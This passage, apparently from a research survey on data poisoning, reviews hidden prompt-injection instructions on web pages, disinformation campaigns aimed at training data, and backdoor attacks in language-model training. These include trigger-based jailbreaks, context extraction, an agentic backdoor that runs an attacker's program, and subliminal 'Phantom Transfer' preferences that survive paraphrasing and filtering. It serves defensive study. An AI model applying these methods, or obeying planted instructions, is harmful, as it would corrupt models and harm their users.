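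To study motives, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 instructions found with two search engines for internet-connected servers, making 15,387 in all. An instruction could have several aims. More than half were meant to disrupt whatever system was processing the page, mostly through requests for random or endless output. About 27% were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from reuse, and 20% to make bots reveal themselves. Around 10% were meant to promote something, for instance through demands for a favourable review or a citation. These most resemble a planted line requesting praise of Halvorn. Thirteen instructions were meant to obtain secrets or hidden prompts.

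#### What text extraction would discard

Most of these instructions would never reach a generator that works from extracted text. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and a tool that extracts text from the page itself doesn't include them. Others, which bring the total to 70%, were in code comments, metadata, or structured data meant for search engines, which extraction tools normally drop as well.

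The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in a browser three months later, only 236 of these were visible to a human visitor. Many had disappeared by then, and 2,703 were present but concealed, for example in text the same colour as the background, in tiny type, or underneath another element. An extraction tool that reads the code without drawing the page can't distinguish white text on a white background from any other text. It may drop elements that the code marks as hidden, but only a small part of the concealed cases were marked this way.

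Extraction to plain text therefore removes most hidden instructions and leaves the rest looking like ordinary sentences, with no sign that the site owner hid them from readers. When Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise the pages, the models did not usually obey these instructions, though they obeyed more often when given plain text.

The instructions in page elements were on about 3,300 pages. Even if all of them had come from Common Crawl, that would be fewer than 3 per million. A collection of 339 million pages, the number that went into FinePhrase, would contain at most about 930 such pages, assuming it had the same mix of pages as the October 2025 crawl and the filters removed them at the same rate as other pages.

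These counts are a lower bound. The search covered known phrases, nearly all in English, so it would miss a politely worded request to mention a brand of paint, as well as instructions that a site shows only to AI crawlers. More than half of the matches in Common Crawl failed validation as real instructions, but even these may not be entirely harmless to a generator, because a tutorial that quotes a malicious instruction puts the same words into the prompt as a page that plants it.

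Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive and found that 65.8% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then. A developer who combines several years of crawls could collect the same instruction repeatedly.

Google ran a similar search on several releases of Common Crawl and reported its results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to get promoted in AI answers, requests to leave a site alone, and a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise may be from a very low base.

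### Campaigns aimed at training data

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence language models on a large scale. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), its roughly 150 sites republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

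*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Common Crawl held 37 archived pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full directory of its pages, which makes it easier to crawl. A monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up only 20 pages in a million. The absolute number is still far higher than the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

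Nobody has shown that these pages changed a model. DFRLab tests for this by giving a model the opening sentence of an article and seeing whether it can continue word for word. This works best with a base model, which has not been trained as a chatbot. The large base model DFRLab used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off in December 2023, and most Pravda pages are newer than that. DFRLab nevertheless writes that the material will almost certainly skew future models, which goes beyond its evidence.

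DFRLab's tests on older material gave mixed results. Llama reproduced almost verbatim a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. But Llama could not continue articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Doppelgänger influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always end up in the training data. That is probably right, but the test can't confirm it, because a model may learn from an article without memorising it well enough to reproduce it.

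A Chinese network called Glassbridge failed to get its articles into Common Crawl because its sites load them with scripts. Common Crawl archived empty pages, just as it archives empty advertising slots. The network's paid press releases were in the page code itself, and Llama could reproduce one of them almost word for word, along with the phone numbers of some of the companies involved.

The evidence for influence from state media in general is stronger. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, combined searches of open training corpora, pre-training experiments and audits of commercial models, and concluded that government control of the media already affects what models write, through their training data. State media also accounts for much more text than Pravda does. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million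 state-media articles, in 114 languages, in FineWeb's crawl data. Governments publish most of this text for human readers, so it is not poison in the usual sense, but it shows that large quantities of one-sided text can reach and affect models without any special effort to get past the filters.

#### Influence through search

Several widely reported cases of "poisoned" chatbots involve search results rather than training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. No developer collects, filters and trains on a page that quickly, so the chatbots must have found it through search.

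The same caution applies to tests of Pravda's influence. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports an audit in which researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked narratives. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. A chatbot that cites such a site has probably just retrieved it, so these rates are weak evidence for or against Pravda's influence on training data. They matter more for pipelines that retrieve documents and give them to the generator.

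#### Projects against scrapers

Some people plant text to damage models in general, not to make them say anything in particular. Futurism described Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026 that tries to feed AI companies' crawlers data that will make their models worse. Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. An add-on for the forum software Discourse, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, puts hidden links to such data on every forum page. By default, it also tells crawlers in the site's robots.txt file not to follow those links, because it targets companies whose crawlers ignore such rules. Common Crawl obeys them, so the poison should never reach its archive or developers who rely on that archive.

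Nepenthes is an older tool with a similar purpose. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes how it leads crawlers through an endless maze of pages and can feed them text generated by a simple statistical program. Repetition and quality filters are designed to catch roughly this kind of text. Public sources document what both projects serve to crawlers, but report no measured effect on any model.

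### Screening the sources

Graf and colleagues suggest several ways to keep planted text out of a corpus, none of which they tested. One is to have extraction tools separate comments from the main text and either remove them or filter them on their own. Removing them would stop the Halvorn comment before it reached a generator, but it would also discard a lot of useful text, because comments are the main content of forums, including the Reddit pages behind one of the Olmo datasets. Filtering would keep more of the comments, but a fluent comment about paint would probably pass. Neither approach would stop text planted on pages that the adversary owns.

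Developers can also judge a page by where it comes from. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, and some developers already block whole domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops known sources of disinformation and domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Blocking a domain takes little effort and works well against an operation that publishes on its own domains.

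Blocklists work less well once the content has spread. *SWARM* (2026) tested one on 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained annotators had labelled by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The blocklist missed most of the supporting documents because they also appeared on mainstream sites. Language models that classified each document by its content did better, but the best reached an F1 score of only 0.73. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Weaker models often classified articles about a narrative as endorsing it. Even if a developer blocks every copy on the Pravda network, the original articles remain online elsewhere.

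Another suggestion is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this could serve as one signal among several but hardly as grounds for deletion. The comparison also needs an earlier copy without the planted text, which a new page doesn't have. A comparison over three months would have missed most of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, because 93% of the pages with a copy from three months earlier already contained one then.

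The delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia may be a better use of repeated snapshots. They suggested freezing a copy, waiting, and then applying any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Web crawls have no trusted moderators, but many sites delete spam. A developer could wait for the next crawl and drop any comment that had vanished by then, though the data would be slightly older.

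One proposed remedy for expired addresses was to store a cryptographic hash of each file, a value that changes if the file changes at all. Checking the hashes stops the attack completely, but it also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million pictures from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For text from Common Crawl, a hash could prove that nobody had altered the stored copy, but not that the page was free of planted text when the crawler visited it.

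Website owners can make it harder to plant text in comments by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and removing repetitive comments. Many pages with comments run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could prevent much of this planting.

For synthetic data, the developer has to apply these checks to the seeds, because a rewrite has no web address. A developer who records which page each rewrite came from can delete a page's rewrites if that page later turns out to be part of a campaign.

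## Rewriting tests: which planted content survives a paraphrase

Once a planted page has passed the filters, a generator may paraphrase it. Graf and colleagues tested this step in an appendix to their study of web comments. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, used a model to rewrite the pages, and counted how many still contained the poison. The survival rates of 65.3% and 1.2% in the worked example come from this test.

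### The four attacks

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) originally designed the attacks for *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which tested whether poison from pre-training outlasts the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

A denial-of-service attack makes the model write gibberish whenever its input contains a trigger. A publisher could put the trigger on its own pages to stop chatbots from using them. Context extraction makes the model repeat the text before the trigger, which could expose the confidential instructions a company gives its chatbot. Jailbreaking makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger.

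Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The model learns to favour one product over another, or to get a fact wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. The Halvorn comment is an attack of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chat transcripts, which Graf and colleagues turned into short questions and answers that could pass as comments. For the gibberish attack, the answer was 256 random characters. For context extraction, the answer repeated the question word for word. The jailbreak examples were harmful exchanges from a public dataset with a trigger added to the question. The belief examples compared two similar entities and favoured one.

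### What GPT-4o-mini kept

Graf and colleagues followed the method of Maini and colleagues. They cut each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words, or about 300 tokens, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one separately, using Maini and colleagues' prompt for Wikipedia style. They then joined the paraphrases into a new document and checked it for the poison, either with a text search or by asking GPT-4.1.

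| Planted content | Documents | What counted as survival | Survived | Survived as question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and garbled text (GPT-4.1) | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Repetition after a trigger | 310 | Exact repetition (text search) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak: trigger | 300 | Exact trigger (text search) | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Jailbreak: harmful answer | 300 | Content of the answer (GPT-4.1) | 70.0% | not reported |
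| Biased comparison | 300 | The claim (GPT-4.1) | 65.3% | 34.3% |

The two lowest rates amount to three documents each, so the true rate for gibberish could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.4%. Even 3.4% would be far below the rate for claims.

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning and change the words, which largely explains the results in the table. A trigger made of random characters has no meaning to keep, and it looks like a typing error in text that reads like Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues tried other triggers and got similar or lower rates.

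The repetition attack depends on exact wording. A repetition counted as surviving only if a phrase of at least 20 characters from before the trigger reappeared within 15 characters after it. Rewording either copy breaks the match, and a competent editor would delete a sentence that just repeats the previous one. By contrast, the claim that Citroen is more comfortable than Renault can be worded in many ways and keep its meaning.

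Paraphrasing removed the trigger from at least 93% of the jailbreak attack's documents, so those documents could no longer create the backdoor the adversary wanted, in which a model misbehaves when it sees the trigger. But GPT-4o-mini paraphrased most of the harmful answers instead of leaving them out, so a developer would still end up with harmful text that may be bad training data.

### Claims the rewriter has reason to doubt

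A rewriter might notice that a claim is false and correct it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues tested something close to this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026). They gave nine open models small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for natural sentences in four languages. They made the facts in some sets false by swapping names, places or dates. Another model then scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched its input.

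False facts scored only 0.05 points lower than true ones. This is partly because the models often didn't recognize false facts, since even the largest correctly labelled inputs as true, false or fictional only about half the time. But when the large models had labelled an input as false, their rewrites still scored 4.92 for faithfulness, compared with 4.94 for inputs they had labelled as true.

There were exceptions. Given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. Kochelka and colleagues had told the models to keep every value exactly, which the Wikipedia-style prompt does not do, so an ordinary rewriter might feel freer to correct. (GPT-4o-mini was not among the nine models.)

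A text can also repeat a claim without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate accounts over five rounds. In one condition, the source material included articles from the previous round, while in the other, outside material replaced them. By the last round, articles in the recycling condition contained the complete false claim 7.29 percentage points more often than those in the other condition, but endorsed it 8.33 points less often. The models kept the claim but presented it as something people said.

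GPT-4.1 checked only whether the planted claim was present, so some of the 65.3% may be sentences like "some readers consider Halvorn the only safe paint", which might teach a model less than a flat assertion would.

Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a paper on medical web data, reports an audit of 501 rephrased passages. The rewriter sometimes turned hedged statements into confident ones, and in one case it reversed the advice in a prescribing guideline. When the source was thin or noisy, it could invent a fluent clinical story. A two-sentence comment is also a thin source, so a rewriter might add reasons that the adversary never gave.

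### Evidence of laundering

About 196 of the 300 rewritten pages kept the biased comparison, but only 103 of them kept it as a question and answer. If a developer learned that someone was posting short questions and answers that compare brands, and wrote a filter for that format, it would catch the original pages but miss the other 93 rewrites, nearly half of those that still contain the comparison.

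The format is a weak sign of planted content because many harmless pages use it. Losing the original wording may matter more. An adversary who posts the same comment on thousands of pages leaves identical passages that a developer could find by searching for repeated text. A generator that paraphrases each copy separately will probably word them differently, so the search could miss them. Graf and colleagues did not measure this, but it follows from how paraphrasing works.

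Rewriting can also bring back pages that a quality filter rejected, along with any comments on them. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote web pages of moderate quality and kept the best tenth of the results. About 82% of the rewritten text they added to their training data came from pages that the usual quality filter would have thrown away.

Paraphrasing launders poison only if the poison's effect survives along with its content. The closest evidence comes from benchmark questions that leak into training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on three well-known benchmarks, even though simple text matching failed to detect the reworded questions.

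Developers now look for such leaks by meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds training samples resembling a benchmark question, then uses a model to check whether they match. In two checks, the model caught 87.5% and 79.1% of the contaminated samples, with one false alarm. A similar search could probably find paraphrases of the Halvorn claim, but only if the developer already knew the claim.

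*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poison that still works after another model has paraphrased every sample.

### Other rewriters and other prompts

GPT-4o-mini lost about a third of the biased comparisons, and Graf and colleagues do not say why. It may have treated some of them as clutter, because a comment praising one brand looks a lot like an advertisement. In a sample of 100 rewrites by the trained rewriter in *RePro*, deletion was the second most common operation after paraphrasing, and it mostly removed irrelevant material such as advertisements.

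On the other hand, that rewriter kept 95% of the key points in its sources and left out far fewer than two prompt-only methods, one of them Maini and colleagues' WRAP. If it treated a planted claim as a key point, it would probably keep the claim more often than GPT-4o-mini did. It would probably also keep the format, because its training rewards preserving a document's structure. More poison might then survive, but in a form that is easier to spot.

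Whether planted content survives also depends on the rewriting prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked a model to work out the purpose of a page and reason about how to achieve it before writing an improved version. A model prompted this way might drop a comment about vaccines from a travel blog as off topic, but expand the same comment into a paragraph on a forum page about vaccines. If a developer uses the question-and-answer style from WRAP, every rewrite has that format, so the format no longer distinguishes poison from other text.

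Model size probably makes less difference, at least in English. In Kochelka and colleagues' test, models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 4.97 for faithfulness in English, and the smallest models averaged 4.70. Small rewriters may garble more claims, but probably not enough to filter out planted content.

The rates in the table therefore describe one rewriter with one prompt. They are only a rough guide to FinePhrase, because its generator writes maths problems and tutorials. Graf and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4.1's verdicts against human readers' judgments. That matters because Kochelka and colleagues found that changing the judge made the apparent penalty for false facts three to four times as large on the same texts.

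Another gap is whether several rewrites of the same page keep or lose a planted claim independently. If each of four rewrites had an independent 65.3% chance of keeping the claim, at least one would keep it 98.5% of the time. If the outcome depends mainly on the page or the claim, all four might lose it together. The average number of poisoned documents is the same in both cases, but the chance of removing the claim completely is much higher in the second.

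### Training on planted comparisons

Graf and colleagues trained models on the original comparisons to see whether such comments matter once they are in the data. They did not train a model on the rewritten pages.

The experiments planted preferences for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. Each pair had 60 questions with biased answers, of which 40 were planted and 20 were held back for testing. Each run mixed comparisons for one pair into web text from Dolma 3. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

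The test compared the probability a model gave to a biased answer (the adversary's version) with the probability it gave to the same answer with the two names swapped. Clean models gave the adversary's version the higher probability 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. Instruction tuning is the later training, here on clean examples, that teaches a model to answer requests.

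| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, even the smallest dose visibly affected the larger models. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. With 20 test questions per pair, a difference of a point or two could be noise.

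These figures also bear on whether a claim's effect depends on the number or the share of poisoned documents. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant more poison for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model saw about 2.6 million poisoned tokens at 0.1% and shifted by 18.6 points. The 709-million-parameter model saw about 2.8 million at 0.01% and shifted by 17.6 points. With a tenth as much poison in each, the shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively.

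The amount of poison seems to predict the effect better than its share of the training data does, much as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Graf and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is only suggestive, since the models differ in size as well as in data. If the amount does matter more, diluting a planted claim with unrelated text would give little protection, at least on subjects like these, where the web probably contains few pages that contradict it.

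A shift of roughly 10 points took about 260,000 poisoned tokens, or around 5,000 short comments, all copied from 40 originals. A generator would reword such comments instead of repeating them, and we can't tell from these runs whether rewording makes the claim easier or harder to learn.

Zhang and colleagues found more worrying evidence that the effects of poisoning can survive tuning. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then tuned the models on example answers and human preferences. The planted beliefs still had a measurable effect, as did the gibberish and repetition backdoors. The jailbreak backdoor did not make the tuned models consistently less safe.

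The effect faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models, and a smaller amount of poison can't explain why. Their largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens on a single comparison, while Zhang and colleagues spread their belief poison over 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens each if divided evenly. The two groups also used different tuning data, which seems a more likely explanation, but nobody has tested it.

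The format of the poison made little difference before tuning. After tuning, comparisons without question and answer labels had almost no effect on the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points), while those with plain "Q" and "A" labels still had a small effect (+2.8 and +2.2). Since rewriting often strips the format, a claim that survives it may be harder to find but also weaker. This is a guess from small differences, and the unlabelled version had the largest effect on the smallest model. The unlabelled text was also still a question followed by an answer, whereas a Wikipedia-style rewrite might contain no question.

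### Backdoors stated as facts

If statements survive paraphrasing better than dialogue formats and triggers do, an adversary might try to write a backdoor as prose statements. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on such backdoors. They targeted an agent that runs commands on its user's computer, and the backdoor was meant to make it download and run a program from the adversary's server.

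The experiment compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as change logs, forum answers and manual pages, which stated that the trigger calls for the command. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, and such a path can appear in a user's request without the adversary doing anything.

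Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token set of web text and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it from scratch. After three further stages of clean training, they gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command. In the largest model, declarations with the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of requests, against 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string as the trigger, declarations succeeded on 10.5% and demonstrations on 0.0%. On a single attempt, declarations with the file-path trigger succeeded about half the time.

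They suggest that clean chats can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but don't contradict a fact the model has learned. With declarations and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. By contrast, the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models after tuning.

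Hu and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data without testing rewriting, so we can only infer from other results how a declaration would fare in a generator. The rare string would probably disappear, as Graf and colleagues' trigger usually did. The file-path trigger is more likely to survive, because a company's name means something and a rewriter is therefore more likely to keep it. The backdoor might still work even if the rest of the path changed, since it worked as well on paths that were absent from the poison as on those in it.

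The command is the more fragile part because it contains a web address, and the attack fails if a single character of that address is wrong. A rewriter asked for Wikipedia-like prose might write that a setup script runs automatically and leave out the command. A rewriter working on technical documentation or code would be more likely to copy the command exactly.

The attack also needed a lot of text, about 500,000 documents for a poisoning rate of 0.1%. In single runs with only 250 documents, the file-path trigger did not work at any of the three model sizes. If declarations survived rewriting as often as biased comparisons did, and each page yielded four rewrites, an adversary would need to get about 190,000 pages into the generator to produce 500,000 poisoned documents.

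Hu and colleagues had a model write their poison in 50 styles on 10,000 topics so that the rule would appear in many different contexts. A developer who turns each page into several kinds of document would give the adversary a little of that variety. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an adversary can plant behaviour that doesn't depend on a fixed string, such as slipping subtle flaws into whatever code the agent is editing. A generator could freely reword a description of that behaviour without breaking it.

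## Training tests: does paraphrasing poisoned data protect the model

Two groups have tested whether rewriting poisoned data protects the model trained on it. Each poisoned a set of short training examples, had a language model rewrite all of them, and fine-tuned other models on the result. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions do. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, recommend rewriting as a defence, while Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on it against a sophisticated attack.

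### Rewriting backdoored examples

Halloran and Bhatt started with five known backdoors, all of which make a model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. The trigger is a made-up word in one, a phrase about an AI company in another, and a statement of the year in a third. The other two use several triggers, either separately or all at once. For each backdoor, they had a model rewrite 800 training examples, half of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the rewrites.

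The rewriter was an open 8-billion-parameter model that no longer refuses harmful material. Halloran and Bhatt tried four prompts. One asked only for a paraphrase. A general security prompt, adapted from earlier work on prompt injection, asked for a version that was secure, relevant and consistent. A safety prompt told the rewriter that an attacker had added harmful content and asked it to rephrase the text without the malicious intent. The last, which they call open-book benign rewriting, added three harmless samples to the safety prompt.

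The table shows how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, averaged over the five backdoors.

| Rewriting before training | Llama (1B) | Qwen (1.5B) | Qwen (7B) | Llama (8B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 84.2% | 74.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 50.3% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| General security prompt | 53.9% | 34.7% | 28.4% | 54.4% | 42.9% |
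| Safety prompt | 45.9% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| Safety prompt with benign samples | 31.2% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 44.6% | 30.7% |

A plain paraphrase cut the attack's average success rate by 45%. Telling the rewriter about the attacker reduced it almost no further. The benign samples lowered the average by roughly another ten points, though on the largest Llama model the rate was only 2.4 points lower than with a plain paraphrase. Rewriting also did better on average than the defences that leave the poison in the data. The best of those, CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the trained model generates text, left an average success rate of 49.0%.

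Paraphrasing left as much as 41.0%, which is a little surprising because GPT-4o-mini removed the trigger from at least 93% of documents in Graf and colleagues' test. Their triggers were mostly meaningless strings, whereas a company name or a year has meaning, so a rewriter may be more likely to keep it.

Alternatively, the rewriter may have deleted the trigger but left a harmful request with a harmful answer. Such examples would teach a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. Halloran and Bhatt would still count this as a successful backdoor, because they count any reply that isn't a refusal. They don't report how often the same models complied without the trigger, which would have shown whether compliance depended on it. They also don't make clear whether the rewriter edited the answers or only the requests (the safety prompt refers to a "query").

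### How the benign samples are chosen and what they cost

Open-book benign rewriting uses the same kind of search step as retrieval-augmented generation. An embedding model converts each training example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares that list with those of harmless samples from the public dataset UltraFeedback and adds the three closest samples to the rewriter's prompt as examples of how to write. For a request about making explosives, the closest samples might be ordinary chemistry questions, which serve as examples of safe writing on a related subject.

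The developer therefore needs a collection of text that is already trustworthy. If it came from the open web, an adversary could plant text in it too.

The extra computing time was modest. For one backdoor on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewriting, training and testing took 6.48 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 4.68 minutes for training and testing alone. Many developers already rewrite their data, so a comparison with plain paraphrasing is more useful to them. Paraphrasing the 800 examples took 0.43 minutes, and rewriting them with benign samples took 1.13 minutes. At that ratio, the method would more than double the time needed for a rewriting step.

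Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote LIMA, a clean instruction dataset, to see whether the method damages good data. On average across seven benchmarks, models trained on the version rewritten with benign samples did no worse than models trained on the original.

### The theorem behind the method

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that the benign samples make safe output more likely. They treat the rewriter as being in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M), and assume that the prompt affects the output only by changing the probability of each state. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds of the benign state once the samples are in the prompt:

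P(B | with samples) / P(M | with samples) = [P(samples | B) / P(samples | M)] · [P(B | without samples) / P(M | without samples)]

Halloran and Bhatt assume that the samples are more probable in the benign state than in the malicious one, because the samples come from a benign collection. The first bracket is then greater than 1, so the odds of the benign state must rise. They conclude in a second theorem that the rewritten text is also more likely to be benign.

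The argument relies mainly on the assumption that the first bracket exceeds 1, which is already close to the conclusion. The formula also treats the samples as independent of the example being rewritten, given the state, but the search step picks them because they resemble that example. A smaller problem is that the second theorem claims a strict improvement, while its proof assumes only that the benign state is at least as likely as the malicious one to produce benign text. If the two were equally likely to do so, the samples would make no difference.

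Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not establish how large the benefit is. Suppose the benign state has a probability of 60% without the samples. If the samples are twice as probable in the benign state, its probability rises to 75%. If they are only 1% more probable, it rises to 60.2%. The theorem also concerns the rewritten text rather than the model that later trains on it, so evidence that the method protects the model has to come from the experiments.

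### Poison without a trigger

In a separate experiment, Halloran and Bhatt used poison that has no trigger. They mixed 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests into 4,900 harmless ones, rewrote the whole set, and fine-tuned the same four models. They measured how often each model complied with 323 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test.

| Training data | Average compliance | Range over four models |
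|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 13.1% | 2.1% to 27.2% |
| Poisoned, no rewriting | 69.1% | 57.2% to 76.2% |
| Plain paraphrase | 61.9% | 57.5% to 73.3% |
| General security prompt | 44.4% | 35.1% to 57.8% |
| Safety prompt | 59.8% | 49.2% to 71.5% |
| Safety prompt with benign samples | 31.1% | 25.9% to 34.5% |

Plain paraphrasing barely helped, and on the two Llama models it didn't help at all. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that most harmful answers survived a paraphrase.

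The benign samples cut compliance by more than half, but the models still complied much more often than before the poisoning. The largest Llama model's compliance rate rose from 2.1% to 33.4%.

The Halvorn comment has no trigger either, so a plain paraphrase would probably protect a model from it about as poorly. The safety prompt mentions false information, but a rewriter can only remove falsehoods it detects, and a paint recommendation does not look malicious.

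### Subliminal learning

Draganov and colleagues built their attack on an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love owls and then have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too, though it has never seen the instruction or any text about owls.

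*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models in the original study named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The effect appeared to depend largely on the teacher and student sharing a base model, which suggested that the numbers carried a signal only a closely related model could pick up.

A paraphraser can pass on a preference in the same way, which matters if it is used as a defence. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They kept only paraphrases that a judge model scored as almost perfectly faithful and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. Compared with a model trained on neutral paraphrases, its preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. The effects were small for elephants and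 wolves and unclear for owls. The preference for dolphins rose almost as much (18.1 points) when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) replicated this kind of transfer through paraphrases with a preference for tigers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In both studies, the paraphraser and the student were the same model. A developer could therefore reduce this risk by paraphrasing with a model from a different family than the one being trained.

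### A hidden preference in 52,000 short answers

Draganov and colleagues designed an attack, Phantom Transfer, to work on realistic data and on students unrelated to the teacher. The teacher, either Google's Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, answered the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. Each prompt included a request for the shortest possible answer, and the teacher also had a hidden instruction to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom.

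They then deleted any answer that matched a long list of words related to the target. A judge model given information about the attack rated each remaining answer three times, and they deleted any it rated even slightly suspicious. The result looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For instance, when asked to explain what an API is, the answer in the pro-UK set is "A software intermediary."

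The test of the paraphrase defence used GPT-5.1-mini to reword every answer in the datasets written by Gemma 3. Four students were trained on the reworded data, and each was asked 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country." The table shows how often the answer was the teacher's target. The first figure in each cell is for the control, which was the poisoned data with a random 10% removed, and the second is for the paraphrased data.

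| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 44% | 80% → 60% | 33% → 8% | 50% → 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% → 32% | 78% → 24% | 59% → 22% | 36% → 52% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 58% → 46% | 98% → 70% | 18% → 8% | 48% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 64% → 40% | 72% → 46% | 35% → 27% | 32% → 22% |

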